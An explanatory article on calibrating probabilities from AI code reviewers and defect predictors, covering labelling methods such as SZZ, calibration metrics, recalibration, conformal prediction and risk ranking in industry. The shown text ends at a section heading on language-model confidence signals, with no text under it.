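# Can AI code reviewers give calibrated probabilities that code is correct or safe?

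## What the probability refers to and how it is scored

An AI code reviewer uses a language model to read a proposed change to a program and comment on possible faults, such as bugs, security holes, and cases the author forgot. Some of its comments are wrong, so a developer has to decide how much time to spend on each one. A probability would help with that decision if it were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the comments marked 80% point to real faults. Whether AI code reviewers can give calibrated probabilities depends a good deal on what the probability refers to, because "this comment is right" and "this code is safe" are very different claims.

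### Code review and its tools

In code review, which predates AI tools, a programmer proposes a change (also called a commit, diff or pull request) to a codebase, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, the colleague comments on particular lines, the programmer replies or edits the code, and eventually someone approves the change and merges it. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), developers spend 10 to 15% of their time on code review.

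A static analyser is a program that looks for faults in source code using fixed rules or logic, without running the code. For example, a rule might follow a variable from where the program sets it to where the program uses it, and raise a warning if the variable could be empty on some path between the two. Anyone can inspect the rule behind each warning. But because a rule either matches or doesn't, the warning usually comes with a coarse grade of confidence at best.

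Defect predictors are statistical models, trained on past data, that estimate how likely a file or a change is to contain a defect, without looking for a particular fault. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) studies predictors that assess each change as it arrives. Its datasets describe a change by 17 measurements, including the number of lines added and deleted, the number of files touched, the developer's experience and the number of past defects in those files. The predictor outputs a number such as 0.8 and classes the change as defective if that number reaches a threshold, typically 0.5. The developer learns that the change is risky, but not which line may be at fault.

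Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes an AI code reviewer built on the company's Claude models. Several agents (instances of the model, each with its own task) read the change in parallel, in the context of the whole codebase, and each looks for a different class of problem. A further step checks the candidate problems against how the code behaves and discards the false ones. The rest appear as comments on the relevant lines. Each reported problem, at one place in the code, is called a finding and gets one of three grades: Important for a bug that the author should fix before merging, Nit for a minor issue, or Pre-existing for a bug that the change did not introduce. The grades record only severity, so they don't show that a typo is near-certain or a data leak improbable.

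AI code review can overlap with static analysis. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes a tool that uses fixed rules to select files and match known patterns, and a language-model agent to analyse the code.

This matters more than it did two years ago because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly met that goal, and it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests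 that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with silent approvals held steady at about half.

That evidence comes from one company, which is unusual in having no cap on its spending on AI tools, but the pattern appears elsewhere. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source repositories, though maintainers may have read some of the changes without leaving a record. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the agents' pull requests. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its reviewer,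 according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, calls the queue of pull requests the new constraint on software teams.

Anthropic's reviewer does not approve changes. When it finds nothing, it reports that it detected no issues and leaves the decision to a human. If the human then approves without reading the change, or nobody else looks at it, the report is in effect an approval, and it matters a great deal how likely the code is to be correct or safe given that report.

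### Three probabilities

Suppose an AI reviewer comments that a change to a payment system retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through, and gives the comment a probability of 0.8. The 0.8 is most naturally read as the chance that the fault exists and is where the comment puts it. We call this the finding probability.

Someone deciding whether to hold back the release needs a different number, the change probability, which is the chance that the change contains at least one defect, reported or not. The company's customers instead want the correctness probability, which is the chance that the payment code as a whole is correct and safe.

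Part of the way from findings to changes is simple arithmetic. If a change has several findings, all about faults it would introduce, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If two findings each have a 0.3 probability of being real and are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 0.51. Findings on the same change are seldom independent, since the same misreading of the code can produce both. Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from 0.3 (both are real or both are false) to 0.6 (they are never both real). In either case, it is only a lower bound on the change probability, because it leaves out any fault the reviewer did not report.

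GitHub's figures for its AI reviewer, Copilot, give an idea of how much that omission matters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that 75% of the comments from Copilot's middle tier, Balanced, pointed to real issues. If Balanced gave each comment a probability of 0.75, its finding probabilities would be calibrated for that population of comments. GitHub also estimated that Balanced catches 61% of issues. The other 39% receive no comment and so no probability, and improving the probabilities on the comments would not reveal them. The most thorough tier, Max, runs eight reviewers on the same change and catches an estimated 67%.

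When a reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the change is still defective depends on how common defects are. Consider a reviewer that catches 61% of defects and, as a generous assumption, never raises a false alarm. If 130 of 1,000 changes contain one defect each, the reviewer comments on 79 changes and stays silent on 921, of which 51 are defective. A change that passes without comment then has a 5.5% chance of being defective. If 400 of the 1,000 changes are defective, the reviewer stays silent on 756, of which 156 are defective, and the chance is 21%.

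The same reviewer could put a probability of 1 on every finding and be perfectly calibrated on findings in both cases, yet the chance that a change it doesn't flag is defective differs by a factor of almost four. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of cases in a population in which the event occurs. Base rates for defective changes are hard to know and vary between projects. In the two datasets that Shahini and colleagues use, 8% of 25,150 changes to Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and 13% of 12,374 changes to OpenStack (software for running data centres) count as defective.

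Even a perfect estimate of the probability that a change adds no defect would not give the probability that the whole program is correct. A change that adds no defect to an unsafe program leaves it unsafe, which is why Anthropic's reviewer needs a separate grade for bugs that were already there. Two changes can also be harmless individually but break something together. Correctness further depends on the specification, and safety on what access an attacker has. A finding requires settling these only for the fault it describes, while a claim that code is safe requires settling them in full and covers every fault, including those nobody has thought of.

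### What counts as being right

Scoring a probability requires comparing it with a label, which is a verdict, reached by a stated method, on whether a finding was real or the code was correct. Researchers and companies use different methods to obtain labels, and each method misses different things.

| How the label comes about | What it misses |
|---|---|
| The code passes its tests | Faults that no test exercises |
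| The code matches a known fix exactly | Correct code that someone wrote differently |
| Someone traces a later bug fix back to the change that caused the bug | Defects that nobody has yet found or fixed |
| An expert judges the finding | Whatever the expert overlooks or lacks the context to see |
| The developer acts on the finding | True findings that the developer ignores |
| Someone reproduces the failure | Real faults that are hard to trigger |
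| Someone proves that the code has a stated property | Every property outside the proof, and errors in its assumptions |

Probabilities can be called calibrated only relative to a chosen definition of correct code, and that choice can change the result considerably. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had language models fill in missing lines in functions from 50 open-source Python projects, then checked whether each line passed the tests and whether it matched the original. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 33% of the completions passed all the tests and 24% matched the original line exactly. About half of those that passed did not match the original. Some lines matched the original but failed because the tests were flaky, meaning that their results varied with network conditions or the order in which they ran. A tool that gave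 every completion a probability of 0.33 would be calibrated if "correct" meant passing the tests, but nine percentage points too high if it meant matching the original.

Developer action is the cheapest label, since every review produces it for free, and it is probably the hardest to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers had left on Python projects and counted a comment as resolved when someone on the project marked its thread as resolved. Marking a thread takes one click and need not involve any change to the code. In the other direction, 15,652 comments stayed unresolved, and only 1,056 of these drew a reply. For the remaining 93% there is no telling whether the developer thought the comment wrong, thought it right but not worth the trouble, or never read it. The replies that do exist don't point to a single reason: in a sample of 470 discussions,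 the most common patterns were incorrect suggestions and design decisions that the developers had made on purpose. Only the former clearly count against the reviewer's accuracy. The thumbs-down button on the comments of Anthropic's reviewer has the same trouble built in, since the documentation asks developers to press it if the finding was "wrong or noisy". (Industry has a term, the effective false positive, for a finding that led to no action, true or not.)

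Tracing bug fixes back to their causes can take years. If a defect surfaces after two years, the change that introduced it is labelled clean until then. He and colleagues had to rely on faster signals of quality at the company they studied: how often developers reverted a change, and whether an author opened a bug fix within one or two weeks of merging AI-written code. Neither signal got worse as human review declined. They took this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such short-term proxies miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

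The most labor-intensive way to check a finding is to trigger the failure it predicts. Pogorelec cites a study by the security company Forescout in which AI analysis of networking software produced 312 distinct candidate vulnerabilities, 99 of which researchers confirmed after testing and review. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80 more, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate. Triggering the failure proves that a finding is real, but being unable to trigger it is much weaker evidence that the finding is false, because the researchers may not have found the right input. Counting the other 213 candidates as false would therefore give the lowest possible estimate of the share of real findings.

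*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI code reviewers, built on GitHub pull requests, with reference answers from several sources. Combining sources should help when one catches faults that another misses. However, the reference answers will still omit faults that every source misses, and any errors in them will affect audits that use them.

The labels also apply to different probabilities. Developer action and reproduced failures label individual findings, while a bug fix traced to a change labels that change. Tests and proofs evaluate the code itself, but only a proof can establish correctness, and only for the property it covers. A company with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks therefore has plenty of data for calibrating the probability that a finding is valid, but practically none, from those clicks alone, for calibrating the probability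 that the code is correct.

### The scores

Write p for a stated probability and y for the outcome: 1 if the label on the finding is "real", 0 if it is "false". A reviewer is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p it uses,

P(y = 1 | stated probability is p) = p.

A reviewer is calibrated if, among the reported problems to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p turn out to be real. The definition also applies to code changes and whole programs, with the outcome redefined for each.

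Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often findings turn out to be real. Discrimination is the ability to score real findings above false ones, whatever the numbers used. It is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A reviewer that gave every real finding 0.02 and every false one 0.01 would have perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. Discrimination is enough for a team that only wants to read the most promising findings first. The team also needs calibration if it uses the probability itself in a decision, such as whether a one-in-five chance of an outage justifies an hour of a developer's time.

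A reliability diagram is the usual way to look at calibration. It groups findings into bins by stated probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of findings in each bin that were real against the bin's average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the reviewer is calibrated, below it if the reviewer is overconfident, and above it if the reviewer is underconfident.

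The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With N findings in all, and nᵦ of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |share real in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

where the sum runs over the bins. Zero is perfect. The result depends on how one draws the bins, and Shahini and colleagues describe two schemes, bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of predictions. The choice matters because errors inside a bin can cancel. If half the findings in a wide bin are too confident by ten points and the other half not confident enough by ten points, the bin shows no gap at all.

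The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²,

with the sum running over the findings. Lower is better. It punishes confident mistakes heavily: a false finding stated at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, a false finding stated at 0.5 only 0.25. And it responds to calibration and discrimination together, since the only way to reach zero is to put 1 on every real finding and 0 on every false one.

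A raw Brier score is hard to judge by itself because the base rate affects it so strongly. Consider a tool with no skill that always states the base rate r. Its Brier score is

Brier of the base rate = r × (1 − r).

For a fair coin that is 0.25. For the Qt data, with 8% of changes defective, it is 0.074. A defect predictor with a Brier score of 0.08 on Qt might look excellent to someone with the coin in mind, and it would be doing slightly worse than a sticky note with "8%" on it. The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

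Skill = (Brier of the base rate − Brier of the tool) / Brier of the base rate.

A skill of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the tool does no better than always stating the base rate, and a negative value means it does worse. Small positive values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight reported a skill of about 0.13 for World Cup matches.

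### One hundred findings

To see how the scores behave, suppose an AI reviewer reports 100 findings. It gives 50 of them a probability of 0.9, and 40 of those are real. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.3, and 10 of those are real.

In the upper group, the observed share is 40 out of 50, or 0.8, compared with a stated probability of 0.9. In the lower group, it is 0.2, compared with a stated 0.3. The reviewer is overconfident by 0.1 in both groups, and each group contains half the findings, so the ECE is 0.10.

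For the Brier score, each of the 40 real findings at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each of the 10 false ones contributes 0.81, for a total of 8.5. Each of the 10 real findings at 0.3 contributes 0.49 and each of the 40 false ones contributes 0.09, which also totals 8.5. The sum of 17 over 100 findings gives a Brier score of 0.17. Half of the findings are real, so giving every finding the base rate of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25. The skill is (0.25 − 0.17) / 0.25 = 0.32.

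A tool that assigns 0.5 to every one of the same findings has a perfect ECE of 0, because all the findings fall in one bin where the stated probability and the observed share are both 0.5. Its skill is also 0, and it gives a developer no reason to look at any finding before another. Someone choosing by ECE alone would prefer it to the reviewer with a skill of 0.32, so a low ECE shows very little without the skill score.

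The example also shows that better calibration may improve the score only slightly. If the reviewer had given probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, matching the observed shares, its Brier score would have been 0.16 instead of 0.17, so overconfidence accounts for only 0.01. The remaining 0.16 comes from the reviewer's inability to distinguish real findings from false ones within each group. Only better analysis of the code can reduce that part.

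### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Recalibration uses labelled data to adjust a model's scores so that they match observed frequencies. The two standard methods work on the log-odds of the stated probability, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which ranges from minus to plus infinity and is zero at p = 0.5.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces p by

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The parameter a stretches or squeezes the log-odds, and b shifts them all up or down. The fitted values are those that make the observed labels most probable on data the model did not see in training. Shahini and colleagues warn that reusing the training data makes the calibration look better than it is. Temperature scaling is the same formula with b fixed at zero and a written as 1/T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it.

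On the 100 findings, Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.61 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.2, which are the correct values. Temperature scaling can't do this, because any temperature that lowers 0.9 moves every probability towards 0.5 and so raises 0.3. The best single temperature, about 1.25, gives 0.85 and 0.34, which improves the first group's estimate but makes the second's worse.

| Numbers attached to the 100 findings | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUC |
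|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| After temperature scaling, 0.85 and 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| After Platt scaling, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The AUC stays at 0.80 in the first three rows because both methods keep the findings in the same order, as long as a is positive. The corrected figures are too optimistic because they come from the same findings used for the fit. A fair test would use new findings.

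Platt scaling can produce the useless tool in the last row. If a model's scores have no connection with which findings are real, the fit sets a close to zero, and every rescaled score ends up near the base rate. The ECE drops to almost zero, which makes the recalibration look successful. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and don't report the ECE of any rescaled score whose skill is below 0.05.

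## Defect predictors trained on a project's history

A defect predictor estimates the change probability directly. It compares a change with thousands of earlier ones, usually from the same project, and returns a number that reflects how often similar changes turned out to be defective. It can therefore score a change that an AI code reviewer passed without comment, which the reviewer's finding probabilities can't do. The score's reliability depends on the model, and even more on the records of past defects used to train it.

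### From a change to a number

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that Meta ran on its own code. It estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe fault that affects users, rather than how likely the change is to contain any defect. Its inputs include the number of files and lines changed, the author's experience with those files, and whether earlier changes to them caused an outage. The team calculated close to 100 measurements and kept about a dozen, favouring those that developers could understand and act on.

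Meta's model was a logistic regression, which is also the easiest kind to follow. It multiplies each measurement x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

Training picks the weights that make the labels of past changes most probable. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LApredict, which predicts defects from only the number of lines added. With made-up weights of −3 for the constant and 0.005 per line, a change that adds 10 lines gets a 5% probability of a defect, and one that adds 400 lines gets 27%. A change must add more than 600 lines to get above 50%.

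Other predictors work from the text of the change. DeepJIT turns the commit message and the code into lists of numbers using convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the text. A final layer combines these lists into a probability. CodeBERT4JIT does the same with CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code and ordinary language.

Zeng and colleagues found that DeepJIT's published program never reads the code. It replaces each changed file with the same fixed label, so the model receives little information about the code beyond the number of changed files. When they fed in the real code, as DeepJIT's original paper describes, the AUC on Qt fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The model also used fairly crude clues from the commit messages. It gave one Qt change an 80% probability of being defective largely because the message contained "task-number", a phrase that in Qt precedes the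 number of a bug report or a planned feature.

LApredict, which predicts defects from a line count, had a mean AUC of 0.72 across six open-source projects and 310,370 changes, compared with 0.71 for DeepJIT. Discrimination doesn't seem to have improved much since. *Just-in-Time Defect Prediction Using Cost-Efficient Boosting Models* (Jung and Khan, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.74 for the best model it compared. That model finds 71% of defective changes, and judging by the reported scores, a little over a third of the changes it flags are defective.

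A defect predictor's 80% thus means roughly that changes of this size, with this sort of commit message, have usually needed a fix later. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the changes given that score do need one.

### Labels traced back from bug fixes

Training requires knowing which past changes were defective, and nobody makes a record at the moment a bug enters a program. Researchers therefore work backwards from bug fixes, using a procedure named SZZ after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, set out its three steps:

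1. Find the changes that fixed bugs, for example by matching commit messages with entries in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that a fix deleted or modified, look up the last earlier change that touched the line. Version-control systems such as Git keep this record.
3. Drop the candidates that can't be responsible, such as changes made after someone had already reported the bug.

The remaining candidates get the label "defective". Every other change in the project counts as clean.

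In the earlier example, a change retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through, and the natural fix adds the missing check. If the fix deletes nothing, step 2 has no line to look up, and the faulty change stays in the data as clean. Since 2013, Linux kernel developers have named the faulty change in the fix itself, and Lyu and colleagues used 76,046 of these pairs to test six versions of SZZ. About 17% of the fixes gave SZZ nothing to trace. In over 13% of cases, the faulty change and the fix had no file in common. For example, one faulty change altered a constant that several files shared, so each file needed a unit conversion. The author forgot one file, and the fix was made there, in a file the faulty change had not touched.

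All six versions had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60, so roughly half of the changes they flagged had not introduced the bug, and they missed roughly half of the changes that had.

Changes are often wrongly marked for mundane reasons. A fix may also tidy a comment or some indentation, and basic SZZ then marks the last change to those lines. Merging or reorganising code causes similar errors. Sometimes the supposed fix did not fix a bug, because someone had filed an improvement request as a bug. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) treats these misfiled entries as the more severe of the two main sources of wrong labels, and its authors knew of no automated way to detect them.

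Calibration depends more on the balance between SZZ's two kinds of error than on their number. If SZZ wrongly marked exactly as many changes as it missed, the overall defect rate would still be correct. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) reports results on 1,115 fixes whose developers had named the faulty change. Basic SZZ had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.69. R-SZZ, a version that skips cosmetic edits and keeps only the most recent candidate, had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.57. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of changes each version marks for every change that really introduced a bug, which is about 1.8 for basic SZZ and 0.9 for R-SZZ. Predictors trained on these two sets of labels could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of two for the same code, even if each were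 perfectly calibrated to its own labels.

Published defect rates for the same project differ by about as much. Zeng and colleagues counted 15% of Qt changes and 32% of OpenStack changes as defective, compared with 8% and 13% in the data that Shahini and colleagues used. Zeng and colleagues also covered a longer period and traced the labels again. Neither pair of rates is obviously correct.

Delays in finding and fixing defects add another source of error. In the six projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, the median delay between a defect's appearance and its fix ranged from 243 to 526 days. They dropped recent changes from their data because many of the defects in them had yet to surface. Teams that use a predictor daily must likewise train it either on the project as it was a year or more ago or on recent changes that look cleaner than they are.

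*SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which the errors of basic SZZ did not considerably reduce the accuracy of predictors trained on its labels, although the errors of another version did. The result for basic SZZ is less reassuring for calibration than for ranking, because label errors can double the apparent defect rate without altering how the changes rank by risk.

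Language models are improving methods for tracing bugs to the commits that introduced them. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) reports gains in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, of 6.9% to 16% over earlier methods. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) reports a gain of at least nine percentage points from an agent that searches through past versions of the code. A simpler agent, which picks the faulty change from a long list of candidates, did better still. The calibration studies below used older labels.

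### Calibration on Qt and OpenStack

Shahini and colleagues trained DeepJIT, CodeBERT4JIT and LApredict on both datasets and compared the predicted probabilities with the labels. They repeated the training many times on different subsets and set aside some changes to fit Platt scaling and temperature scaling. The table shows averages on the test sets, computed with 15 equal-width bins.

| Predictor and data | ECE as trained | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after temperature scaling | Brier as trained | Brier after Platt scaling |
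|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, OpenStack | 35% | 2% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| DeepJIT, Qt | 33% | 2% | 34% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CodeBERT4JIT, OpenStack | 12% | 4% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CodeBERT4JIT, Qt | 8% | 2% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LApredict, OpenStack | 9% | 8% | 9% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| LApredict, Qt | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

DeepJIT's raw numbers are useless as probabilities. Its scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 in projects where about one change in ten is defective, and in most bins the stated probability was too high. An ECE of 33% on Qt would mean, if nearly all of the error is in that direction, an average stated probability of around 40% against a true rate of 8%. Correcting this requires shifting all the scores down, which Platt scaling can do and temperature scaling can't. (A later base-rate adjustment is another way to make such a shift.)

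The raw outputs of DeepJIT and CodeBERT4JIT have worse Brier scores than a baseline that always predicts the project's defect rate, 8% for Qt and 13% for OpenStack. The baseline's Brier score is 0.074 on Qt and 0.113 on OpenStack, assuming that the test sets have the same defect rates as the full data. After Platt scaling, both predictors beat the baseline, with a skill between 0.07 and 0.25, allowing for rounding. Platt scaling therefore did more here than move every prediction to the base rate, though the skill is modest.

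LApredict looks like the best calibrated of the three before any correction. Platt scaling barely changed it, which is unsurprising because Platt scaling is a logistic regression and LApredict's scores already come from one. However, LApredict's low ECE mostly reflects its accuracy on changes it scored as low-risk. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it found only 2.4% of the defective changes in Qt and 7.8% of those in OpenStack. On Qt, 96% of its predictions fell below 0.5, mostly in the lowest bins, where it is well calibrated. Above 0.3 it alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence, but too few changes score that high to affect the average much. The worst bin on Qt was off by 99 percentage points. LApredict's probabilities are therefore least reliable for a team that wants to act only on high-risk changes.

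LApredict's Brier scores also don't fit the stated defect rates. Its score of 0.12 on Qt is far worse than the 0.074 expected from always predicting the stated 8% defect rate, which is hard to reconcile with an ECE of 3%. More than 8% of the changes used to score LApredict were probably defective, so its Brier scores can't safely be compared with those of the other two predictors.

Platt scaling pushed DeepJIT's and CodeBERT4JIT's probabilities for the defective class below 0.5, so a tool with a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. Before scaling, DeepJIT wrongly flagged 26 to 39% of clean changes. On 1,000 Qt changes, that would mean at least 239 false alarms for at most 80 real defects. The changes rank in the same order before and after scaling.

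Shahini and colleagues count this compression as a complication of Platt scaling, but the problem seems to be the 0.5 threshold. With a base rate of 8%, the odds of a defect are about 1 to 11.5, so a change reaches a probability of 0.5 only if its features are 11.5 times as common among defective changes as among clean ones. Line counts and commit messages rarely provide evidence that strong, so a calibrated probability will rarely exceed 0.5. A sensible threshold depends on how much effort an inspection takes and how much catching a defect saves. If an extra inspection takes one hour and catching a defect saves ten, inspecting is worthwhile when the probability of a defect is at least 10%, provided that inspections reliably find the defect.

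### Other models and other projects

Three predictors and two datasets are a narrow basis for conclusions. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of classifier on 36 public datasets. It includes no language models, and its predictors rate files, classes or functions instead of changes, so the results are only indirect evidence about change-level prediction.

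They found that how well a predictor separated defective from clean code was only weakly related to how well calibrated it was. Across all combinations of classifier and dataset, the rank correlation between AUC and ECE was −0.26 (−1 would mean that a higher AUC always went with a lower calibration error). Many predictors with a high AUC had large calibration errors, and the type of model was little help in predicting which ones. Three of the classifiers combine many small models and compensate for the rarity of defects during training. One, a balanced random forest, had the lowest average ECE of any classifier at 0.10, while the other two had 0.27 and 0.28, close to the worst.

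A model with a low ECE could also make very bad individual predictions. A single decision tree had an average ECE of 0.20, which was better than most, but its probabilities were almost all near 0 or 1. It had the worst log loss of the 16. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes even more severely than the Brier score does.

A new project has no history to learn from, so developers may want to use a predictor trained on another project. Peng and colleagues tested this on 32 of the datasets, training on one project and predicting defects in another from the same collection. They checked whether simple signals of uncertainty, such as how close a probability is to 0.5, still tracked performance and calibration error on the new project. In a collection called PROMISE, greater confidence was correlated with lower calibration error within projects (−0.21) but with higher calibration error across projects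 (0.23). In another collection, 15 of 45 such relationships changed direction; in a third, only 2 did. Most of the correlations were weak to begin with, so some reversals may mean little. Still, a team using another project's predictor can't assume that its confidence relates to performance and calibration error as it did in the original project.

LApredict ranks changes by the number of lines added, whichever project it was trained on, and Zeng and colleagues measured identical AUCs for versions trained on the same project and on other projects. But its weights also reflect the defect rate of the training project. In their data, 41% of changes to JDT, a set of Java programming tools, are defective, compared with 9% of changes to the code review tool Gerrit. A version trained on JDT would rank Gerrit's changes as well as one trained on Gerrit, but it would probably overstate their risk several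 times over.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the need for calibrated scores. Instead of a probability, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For a change, the set can be {clean}, {defective}, or both, which amounts to "don't know". (It can also be empty, if neither label fits.)

*Multimodal Learning on Low-Quality Data with Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration* (2026) gives the general form of the procedure. For defect prediction, it starts with labelled changes that the model did not see in training. Each change gets a strangeness score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true label. With 999 changes and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. For a new change, the set includes every label whose strangeness score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, a label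 needs a probability of at least 30% to be included. A change with a 10% predicted chance of a defect then gets {clean}, one with 80% gets {defective}, and one with 45% gets both labels.

The guarantee holds if the new change is exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. The strangeness of its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the true label. Badly wrong probabilities from the model make the sets less informative but don't affect the guarantee.

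Shahini, Metzger and Pohl (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Just-in-time Conformal Defect Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to DeepJIT and to CC2Vec, an extension of DeepJIT that compares added with removed code. On data from the Qt and OpenStack projects, they could guarantee correctness at the 95% level for only 27% of DeepJIT's predictions and 9% of CC2Vec's.

They also propose the method as a filter for false predictions. For DeepJIT, it removed up to 83% of false positives and 86% of false negatives. It withheld a guarantee from 73% of all predictions, and discarding that many at random would have removed about 73% of the false ones, so the filter is somewhat better than chance. For CC2Vec, it removed up to 90% of false positives and all of the false negatives, but it withheld a guarantee from 91% of predictions, so for false positives, at least, it was no better than discarding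 predictions at random.

The basic guarantee also limits only the overall error rate across all changes. It allows errors on 5% of changes, and because a set with both labels is never wrong, all of those errors can fall on the sets with one label. If these make up 27% of the total, nearly one in five of them could be wrong. The problem is worse when defects are rare. Among 1,000 Qt changes, 80 of them defective, a method could wrongly declare 50 of the defective ones clean and still meet the 95% target. Separate guarantees for defective and clean changes would prevent this, but more sets would contain both labels.

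*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists exchangeability as a condition of the guarantee. That is a strong assumption for software, because changes to a project arrive in a definite order, as developers come and go and the code grows. A team that starts using AI to write most of its code has probably violated the assumption. The guarantee also applies only to the label, so a 95% guarantee on SZZ labels is not a 95% guarantee on actual defects.

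### Ranking by risk

Companies that use defect predictors mostly avoid these difficulties by using only the order of the scores. At Meta, Abreu and colleagues measured how many outage-causing changes the company would have stopped by holding back the riskiest few percent of all changes. The logistic regression caught 19% of them when it held back 5% of changes, and 28% when it held back 10%. A language model they had trained on past changes and their consequences caught about 1.4 times as many at 5% and 1.5 times as many at 10%.

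Meta's risk score has since become part of a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score is a percentile. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%, while some trusted kinds of automated change qualify if they are in the safer half. The paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Such a score separates risky changes from safer ones well, but the probability that a flagged change will cause an incident also depends on how common incidents are. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, that probability is only 0.6%.

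Percentiles have the advantage of staying the same when all the scores shift or stretch. But some changes always rank in the safest 5%, even in a week when every change is dangerous. Meta partly addresses this by letting each part of the company set its own threshold. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), which describes a version of the score based on a language model, gives differing outage rates across products as a reason to keep the threshold adjustable.

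Adams and colleagues report that changes that went through the automated system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that gap may come from the selection of low-risk changes, so it is weak evidence about whether automated review is safer than human review of the same change.

In *Your AI is impressive, but my code does not have any bugs*, Stradowski and Madeyski (2025) ranked defect predictions for Nokia's 5G network software by confidence. False alarms had made some developers hostile to the predictions, and Google's field study of bug prediction also received an unenthusiastic response. Nokia therefore acted on only the ten most confident predictions in each cycle, which gave an estimated return on investment of 3.73. Developers who believed in the tool received more predictions at lower confidence, while sceptics received a few at very high confidence. The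 number of sceptics fell during the project, but this was a single project with no comparison group.

Picking the top ten requires only a good ranking. But Stradowski and Madeyski also propose a break-even point, the confidence level above which a prediction is worth acting on, and a company needs calibrated probabilities to find it.

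## Confidence signals from language models

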